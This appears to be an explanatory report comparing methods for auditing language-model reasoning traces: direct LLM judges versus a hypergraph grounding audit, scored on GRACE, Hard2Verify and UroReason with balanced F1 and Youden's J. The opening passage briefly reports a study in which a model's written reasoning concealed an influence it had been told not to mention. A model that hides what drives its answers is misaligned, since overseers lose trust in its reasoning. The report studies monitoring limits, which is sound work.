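For Qwen3-30B, the share was about 18% and 20% on two sets of mathematics problems and 26% on questions about Wikipedia articles. Some of this may be harmless, such as keeping notation consistent. But when the prompt included a statement that an expert endorsed the model's answer and an instruction not to mention this, the share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics set and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the other. The measure had no consistent relationship with whether answers were right.

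Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring, but argue that nobody should treat it as an explanation of the model's behaviour without further tests. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about checklists, which can confirm what a model states but not why. A model might recommend a scan for a kidney stone and cite the patient's pain and the blood in the urine, both recorded in the notes. To find out whether the blood affected the recommendation, an auditor would have to remove that finding from the notes and ask the model again.

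## How accurate are these audits?

Researchers measure how often an auditor is right by comparing its judgments of the steps in a set of traces with people's labels for the same steps. The auditor does not see these labels, which are used only for testing. It does not need labels to audit a new trace.

### Scoring an auditor

Sensitivity here is the share of good steps that the auditor accepts, and specificity is the share of bad steps it flags. Doctors may expect the opposite, because a medical test's sensitivity is how well it detects illness.

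Suppose people label T1 and T3 in the bridge trace as good and T2, T4 and T5 as bad. An auditor flags T2 and T5 but passes T4 because the subtraction is correct. Its sensitivity is 2/2, or 1, and its specificity is 2/3, or 0.67. Balanced F1, the score used earlier for the jury of models, is the harmonic mean of the two:

balanced F1 = 2 × sensitivity × specificity / (sensitivity + specificity)

In this example it is 0.8.

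An auditor that labels steps by tossing a coin has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which gives a balanced F1 of 0.5. One that accepts 90% of steps at random scores only 0.18, although both are guessing. Balanced F1 therefore partly rewards an auditor for flagging more steps, even if it picks them at random.

### Direct judges on GRACE

GRACE is the closest match to a grounding audit, because its labels show whether the context supports each step. Pham and colleagues gave each judge the context, the question, the whole trace and the list of error types. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

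| Judge | Grounded or not | Naming the error type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GRACE | 66.0 | 58.0 |

These are ordinary F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so they aren't comparable with balanced F1. The first column appears to measure how well a judge finds ungrounded steps. If so, a judge that flagged every step would average about 55, which is more than the two 8-billion-parameter models scored before they were trained on GRACE's machine-labelled traces. That training raised both models well above 55.

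All the judges were worse at identifying the type of error than at detecting that there was one. The human annotators also agreed less on the type of error than on whether there was one. The annotators' agreement (κ) and the judges' F1 scores are on different scales, so the figures don't show how close Gemini 3.1 Pro comes to a human annotator.

The test is also harder for some models than for others, because its traces were chosen based on disagreements among a Gemma 4 model and two Qwen3.5 models. When judges disagree about whether a step is grounded, at least one must be wrong. The four-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B may therefore be smaller on ordinary traces.

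### Hard2Verify and UroReason

The hypergraph audit has been tested on two other sets of human labels, one in mathematics and one in medicine. The mathematics set, which was also used to test the jury of models, comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators, most of them with advanced mathematical training, then spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and could consult the official solutions. A step counted as good only if it was both correct and sufficiently justified, and any step derived from an earlier mistake counted as bad. The annotators labelled 1,080 steps good and 780 bad.

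Pandit and colleagues tested 29 automatic judges. GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 0.858 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, reached 0.746, but GPT-4.1 scored 0.247 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.184. The weak judges accepted almost everything, so their sensitivity was close to 1 and their specificity close to 0. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators caught this error, but an open-weight judge accepted the step.

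Specificity also depended on which model had written the solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, and every judge caught the largest share in Claude Sonnet 4's. A judge's score on one model's solutions may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another's.

The medical set, UroReason, has 305 segments from 40 paediatric urology cases that Kohli and colleagues collected. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote the reasoning traces. Two physicians (a specialist with more than 25 years of experience and a junior colleague) labelled 160 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. "Uncertain" covered statements that were vague, incomplete, hedged or only partly true. Kohli and colleagues counted these as bad because they could mislead a reader who trusted them, so the test has 160 good segments and 145 bad ones.

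### The hypergraph audit against direct judges

In their July 2026 comparison, Kohli and colleagues used each of four open-weight models both as a direct judge and in the audit. As a direct judge, the model read a whole trace and labelled its steps. In the audit, it labelled only the links between segments, and a program searched for a route from each segment back to the context. Four other models served only as direct judges. The table shows balanced F1 on UroReason and on a random sample of 100 solutions from Hard2Verify.

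| Model | Hard2Verify, direct | Hard2Verify, audit | UroReason, direct | UroReason, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.340 | 0.577 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.531 | 0.676 | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.465 | 0.600 | 0.079 | 0.549 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.724 | – | 0.434 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.679 | – | 0.568 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.621 | – | 0.560 | – |
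| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.362 | – | 0.263 | – |

On UroReason, the audit raised the scores of all four open-weight models. Their scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.370 without the audit and from 0.549 to 0.577 with it. On Hard2Verify, the audit raised the scores of the two weaker judges and lowered those of the two stronger ones, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got the best result by judging directly. Kohli and colleagues conclude that their audit is more reliable than direct judging, especially in medicine.

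The direct judges might have done better on mathematics with a higher output limit. Kohli and colleagues limited the open-weight models to 4,096 tokens of output. A direct judge must cover every step within that limit, while the audit uses a separate output for each link. Pandit and colleagues measured 0.746 for gpt-oss-120B with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 0.684 in Kohli and colleagues' test, although the higher score was on all 200 solutions. Pandit and colleagues also found that raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score from 0.615 to 0.746.

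On UroReason, the four open-weight judges accepted 95% to 99% of the good segments but flagged only 4% to 23% of the bad ones. Part of the reason is that their prompt listed inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted and inconsistent steps as ones to reject, but didn't mention vague or partly true statements, which the physicians' guidelines classed as "uncertain". A judge that accepted every good segment, flagged all 74 incorrect ones and passed all 71 uncertain ones would have a specificity of 0.51 and a balanced F1 of 0.68. None of the eight direct judges did that well, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the over-acceptance.

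The audit also labels each failing segment ORPHAN if it has no usable support, or UNSUPPORTED if it lacks a complete route to the context. The ranges below cover the four open-weight models.

| Label | Medical traces | Mathematical traces |
|---|---|---|
| ORPHAN | 37.7–46.2% | 26.0–32.0% |
| UNSUPPORTED | 6.2–9.8% | 22.9–33.2% |

Kohli and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the fields, with medical reasoning introducing claims without tying them to the case, and mathematical reasoning starting from some support and then breaking down. However, the shares include false alarms, and the audit flagged between 41% and 48% of the good medical segments. The models also differed between the fields, since a small model wrote all the medical traces and three leading models wrote the mathematical ones. The distance filter may also contribute to the difference.

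### More accurate, or only stricter?

An audit can raise balanced F1 just by flagging more steps, so a fair test needs a measure that gives no credit for random flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing automatic judges by Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. Random labelling gives 0 on average, however many steps it accepts, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 and 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 are both 0. Here is J for UroReason, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

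| Model and method | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 0.950 | 0.207 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, audit | 0.525 | 0.641 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, direct | 0.975 | 0.103 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, audit | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4, direct | 0.988 | 0.228 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4, audit | 0.519 | 0.607 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.956 | 0.041 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B, audit | 0.594 | 0.510 | 0.10 |
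| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 0.819 | 0.434 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 0.900 | 0.407 | 0.31 |

The audit's advantage is much smaller when measured by J than by balanced F1. For the four open-weight models, the audit raises average balanced F1 from 0.24 to 0.56, but average J only from 0.11 to 0.14. Gemma 4 does worse with the audit than on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, judging directly, have a higher J than any version of the audit.

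With GPT-OSS-120B, the audit flags about 93 of the 145 bad segments but also 76 of the 160 good ones. When the same model judges the segments directly, it flags about 30 bad segments and 8 good ones. The audit therefore flags 63 more bad segments and 68 more good ones. Bad segments make up 48% of the additional flags, the same as their share of the dataset.

Flagging segments at random would produce a gain in balanced F1 similar to the audit's. Randomly flagging 40% of the segments that Gemma 4 accepted in its direct verdicts would lower expected sensitivity to 0.59 and raise specificity to 0.54. Balanced F1 would then be about 0.56, the same as Gemma's score in the audit. Randomly flagging a quarter of the segments that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted would give about 0.61, higher than any version of the audit scored.

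On Hard2Verify, the audit lowers J from 0.49 to 0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.45 to 0.33 with GPT-OSS-20B. It barely changes J with Gemma 4 (0.34 to 0.36) or Qwen3-30B (0.28 to 0.27), although their balanced F1 rises by about 0.14. Much of the gain in both fields therefore comes from a stricter threshold.

J isn't a perfect measure either. It gives both kinds of error equal weight, and it approaches 0 for any judge that accepts nearly everything, even if that judge could rank the segments well from worst to best. The second flaw probably understates the ability of the open-weight direct judges, which favours the audit. It would be better to have each method give every segment a confidence score, and then compare the methods at the same level of strictness.

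### When a stricter audit is still worth having

A stricter threshold can be useful when missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary check. Suppose a doctor reviews every segment that GPT-OSS-120B flags. Switching from direct judging to the audit finds 63 more bad segments but adds 68 unnecessary checks, or about 1.1 for each bad segment found. Reviewing all 305 segments would find the remaining 52 bad segments but add 84 more unnecessary checks, or about 1.6 for each one found. Missing a clinical error is surely worse than making 1.6 unnecessary checks, so the doctor should read every segment.

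The audit makes more sense when nobody has time for that. Of the 169 segments it flags, 93 are bad, compared with about 80 in a random selection of the same size. The doctor could do equally well with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by reviewing the 75 segments it flags and a random 94 of the others. But a hospital that can't send patient notes to an outside company may have to use an open-weight model on its own computers, and in that case the audit has some value. It also shows where a route to the case notes breaks, which gives the doctor somewhere to start.

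The audit is a poor way to compare models' reasoning. Collot and colleagues show that using a judge multiplies the true difference between two models by a factor of J, which shrinks it. If one model wrote bad segments 10 percentage points more often than another, the GPT-OSS-120B audit would show a difference of only about 1.7 points. It would flag about 48% of segments from a model that wrote no bad ones and 64% from a model that wrote only bad ones.

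These calculations use only 160 good and 145 bad segments, so the 95% margin of error on J for the audit is about ±0.11. That puts J for the GPT-OSS-120B audit between about 0.06 and 0.28, and the Qwen3-30B audit can't be distinguished from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over the best audit falls just short of statistical significance if we treat the two results as independent. Segments from the same case tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. The data neither prove that direct judging with a stronger model is better nor support the claim that the audit is more reliable.

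The published sensitivity of the Qwen3-30B audit on UroReason is also inconsistent. It is 0.594 in the comparison of open-weight models but 0.519 in the comparison with the API models, where this configuration is described as the audit's worst. Only 0.594 matches the reported balanced F1 of 0.549, and 0.519 is the figure for Gemma 4, so 0.519 is probably a copying error. If it were correct, J would be 0.03 instead of 0.10.

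### What the physicians were judging

The physicians judged whether each segment was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust. The audit tests only whether a segment traces to the case notes. The varicocele case, a follow-up visit after testicular pain, shows how the two assessments can differ.

| Segment, in brief | Physicians | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| The pain suggests a "benign vascular or mechanical cause" | Bad: unclear what cause it means | SUPPORTED |
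| Mild pain and no fever make an emergency unlikely | Good | ORPHAN |
| Record the narrowed urethral opening and investigate if urination becomes difficult | Good, though incomplete | ORPHAN |
| No further imaging or surgical referral is needed | Bad: the patient needs a yearly ultrasound | UNSUPPORTED |

The audit passed the first segment even though the physicians found it too vague to trust. Vague claims are easy to support because they commit the writer to little. In the next two rows, the audit flagged segments that the physicians accepted.

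In the last row, the physicians and the audit agree for different reasons. The physicians wanted yearly ultrasounds to track the size of the testis. The audit flagged the segment because every route to it went through another segment that had already failed. If the model had given better-connected reasons for skipping the ultrasound, the audit might have accepted the same bad advice.

The third row also shows that the labels can be questionable. The guidelines told physicians to label incomplete statements "uncertain", which counts as bad, but the incomplete statement in this row counts as good.

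The audit's low J on UroReason could therefore mean that it judges grounding badly, or that grounding is only loosely related to clinical soundness, and the results don't show which. The comparison also favours the direct judges, because they were prompted to assess whether each step was clinically appropriate. GRACE would be a fairer test of the audit because its labels are about support from the context, but no such test seems to have been published.

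### Newer models and other tests

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently repeated the UroReason comparison. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest separate test of a structured check. In its method, a language model rewrites a mathematical proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. A final query turns the error reports into verdicts on the original steps.

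Barkallah and colleagues compared this structured check with a direct judge on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. They ran each method up to eight times and flagged a step if any run flagged it, so each extra run made the method stricter. This let them compare the methods at equal strictness, which the UroReason study didn't do. Both methods found about 90% of the bad steps, but the structured check raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the 109 known errors in a set of 100 mathematics papers. Checking an argument piece by piece can therefore improve accuracy as well as strictness, at least in mathematics. These results don't validate the hypergraph audit, which finds and combines its premises differently.

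Newer models still accept too many bad arguments. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The table shows how well several models judged whether each whole proof was valid. J is calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 |
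| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 0.34 |

Kong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 was no better than gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model, at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, though it was much better at writing proofs. They had picked proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts varied from run to run, so the models would probably do better on an ordinary selection.

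GPT-5.5 caught 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. The second figure is more useful for an audit, because a reader needs to know where an argument fails.

The latest models do very well on at least one related task, checking whether the work of AI agents met criteria written in advance. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a checker reached an ordinary F1 of 0.96 on this task with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.95 with Claude Fable 5.1. The task is easier than a grounding audit in one respect, because the checker doesn't have to work out what each step claims or what support it needs. Even so, the results for older judges may not hold for these models.

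### False flags over a whole trace

False flags add up over a long trace, which is one drawback of cutting it into small segments. The next table shows the chance that a faultless trace gets no flags if the auditor's errors are independent. The last two rows use rates from UroReason.

| Share of good steps flagged | 8-step trace passes | 40-step trace passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 92% | 67% |
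| 5% | 66% | 13% |
| 10% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct) | 43% | 1% |
| 47.5% (GPT-OSS-120B, audit) | 0.6% | almost never |

In practice, an audit's errors aren't independent. In an audit that follows premises, one false flag can cause others later in the same trace. This clustering leaves more faultless traces with no false flags. If an audit falsely flags 5% of correct steps, up to 95% of faultless 40-step traces could pass, with all the false flags falling in the other 5%.

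An auditor has more chances to notice a problem in a trace with several bad steps. A judge that flags 41% of bad steps will flag at least one of three 79% of the time, again assuming that it catches each one independently. Pandit and colleagues found that judges did better on whole solutions than on single steps. GPT-5's balanced F1 was 0.895 for solutions and 0.858 for steps, and gpt-oss-120B's was 0.837 and 0.746. But a judge can correctly reject a solution even when it has flagged the wrong step.

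How much false flags matter depends on how the flags are used. If 5% of correct steps are flagged, someone who checks every flag by hand will waste time on about two steps in a faultless 40-step trace. A program that rejects every trace with a flag would reject 87% of such traces if the errors were independent.
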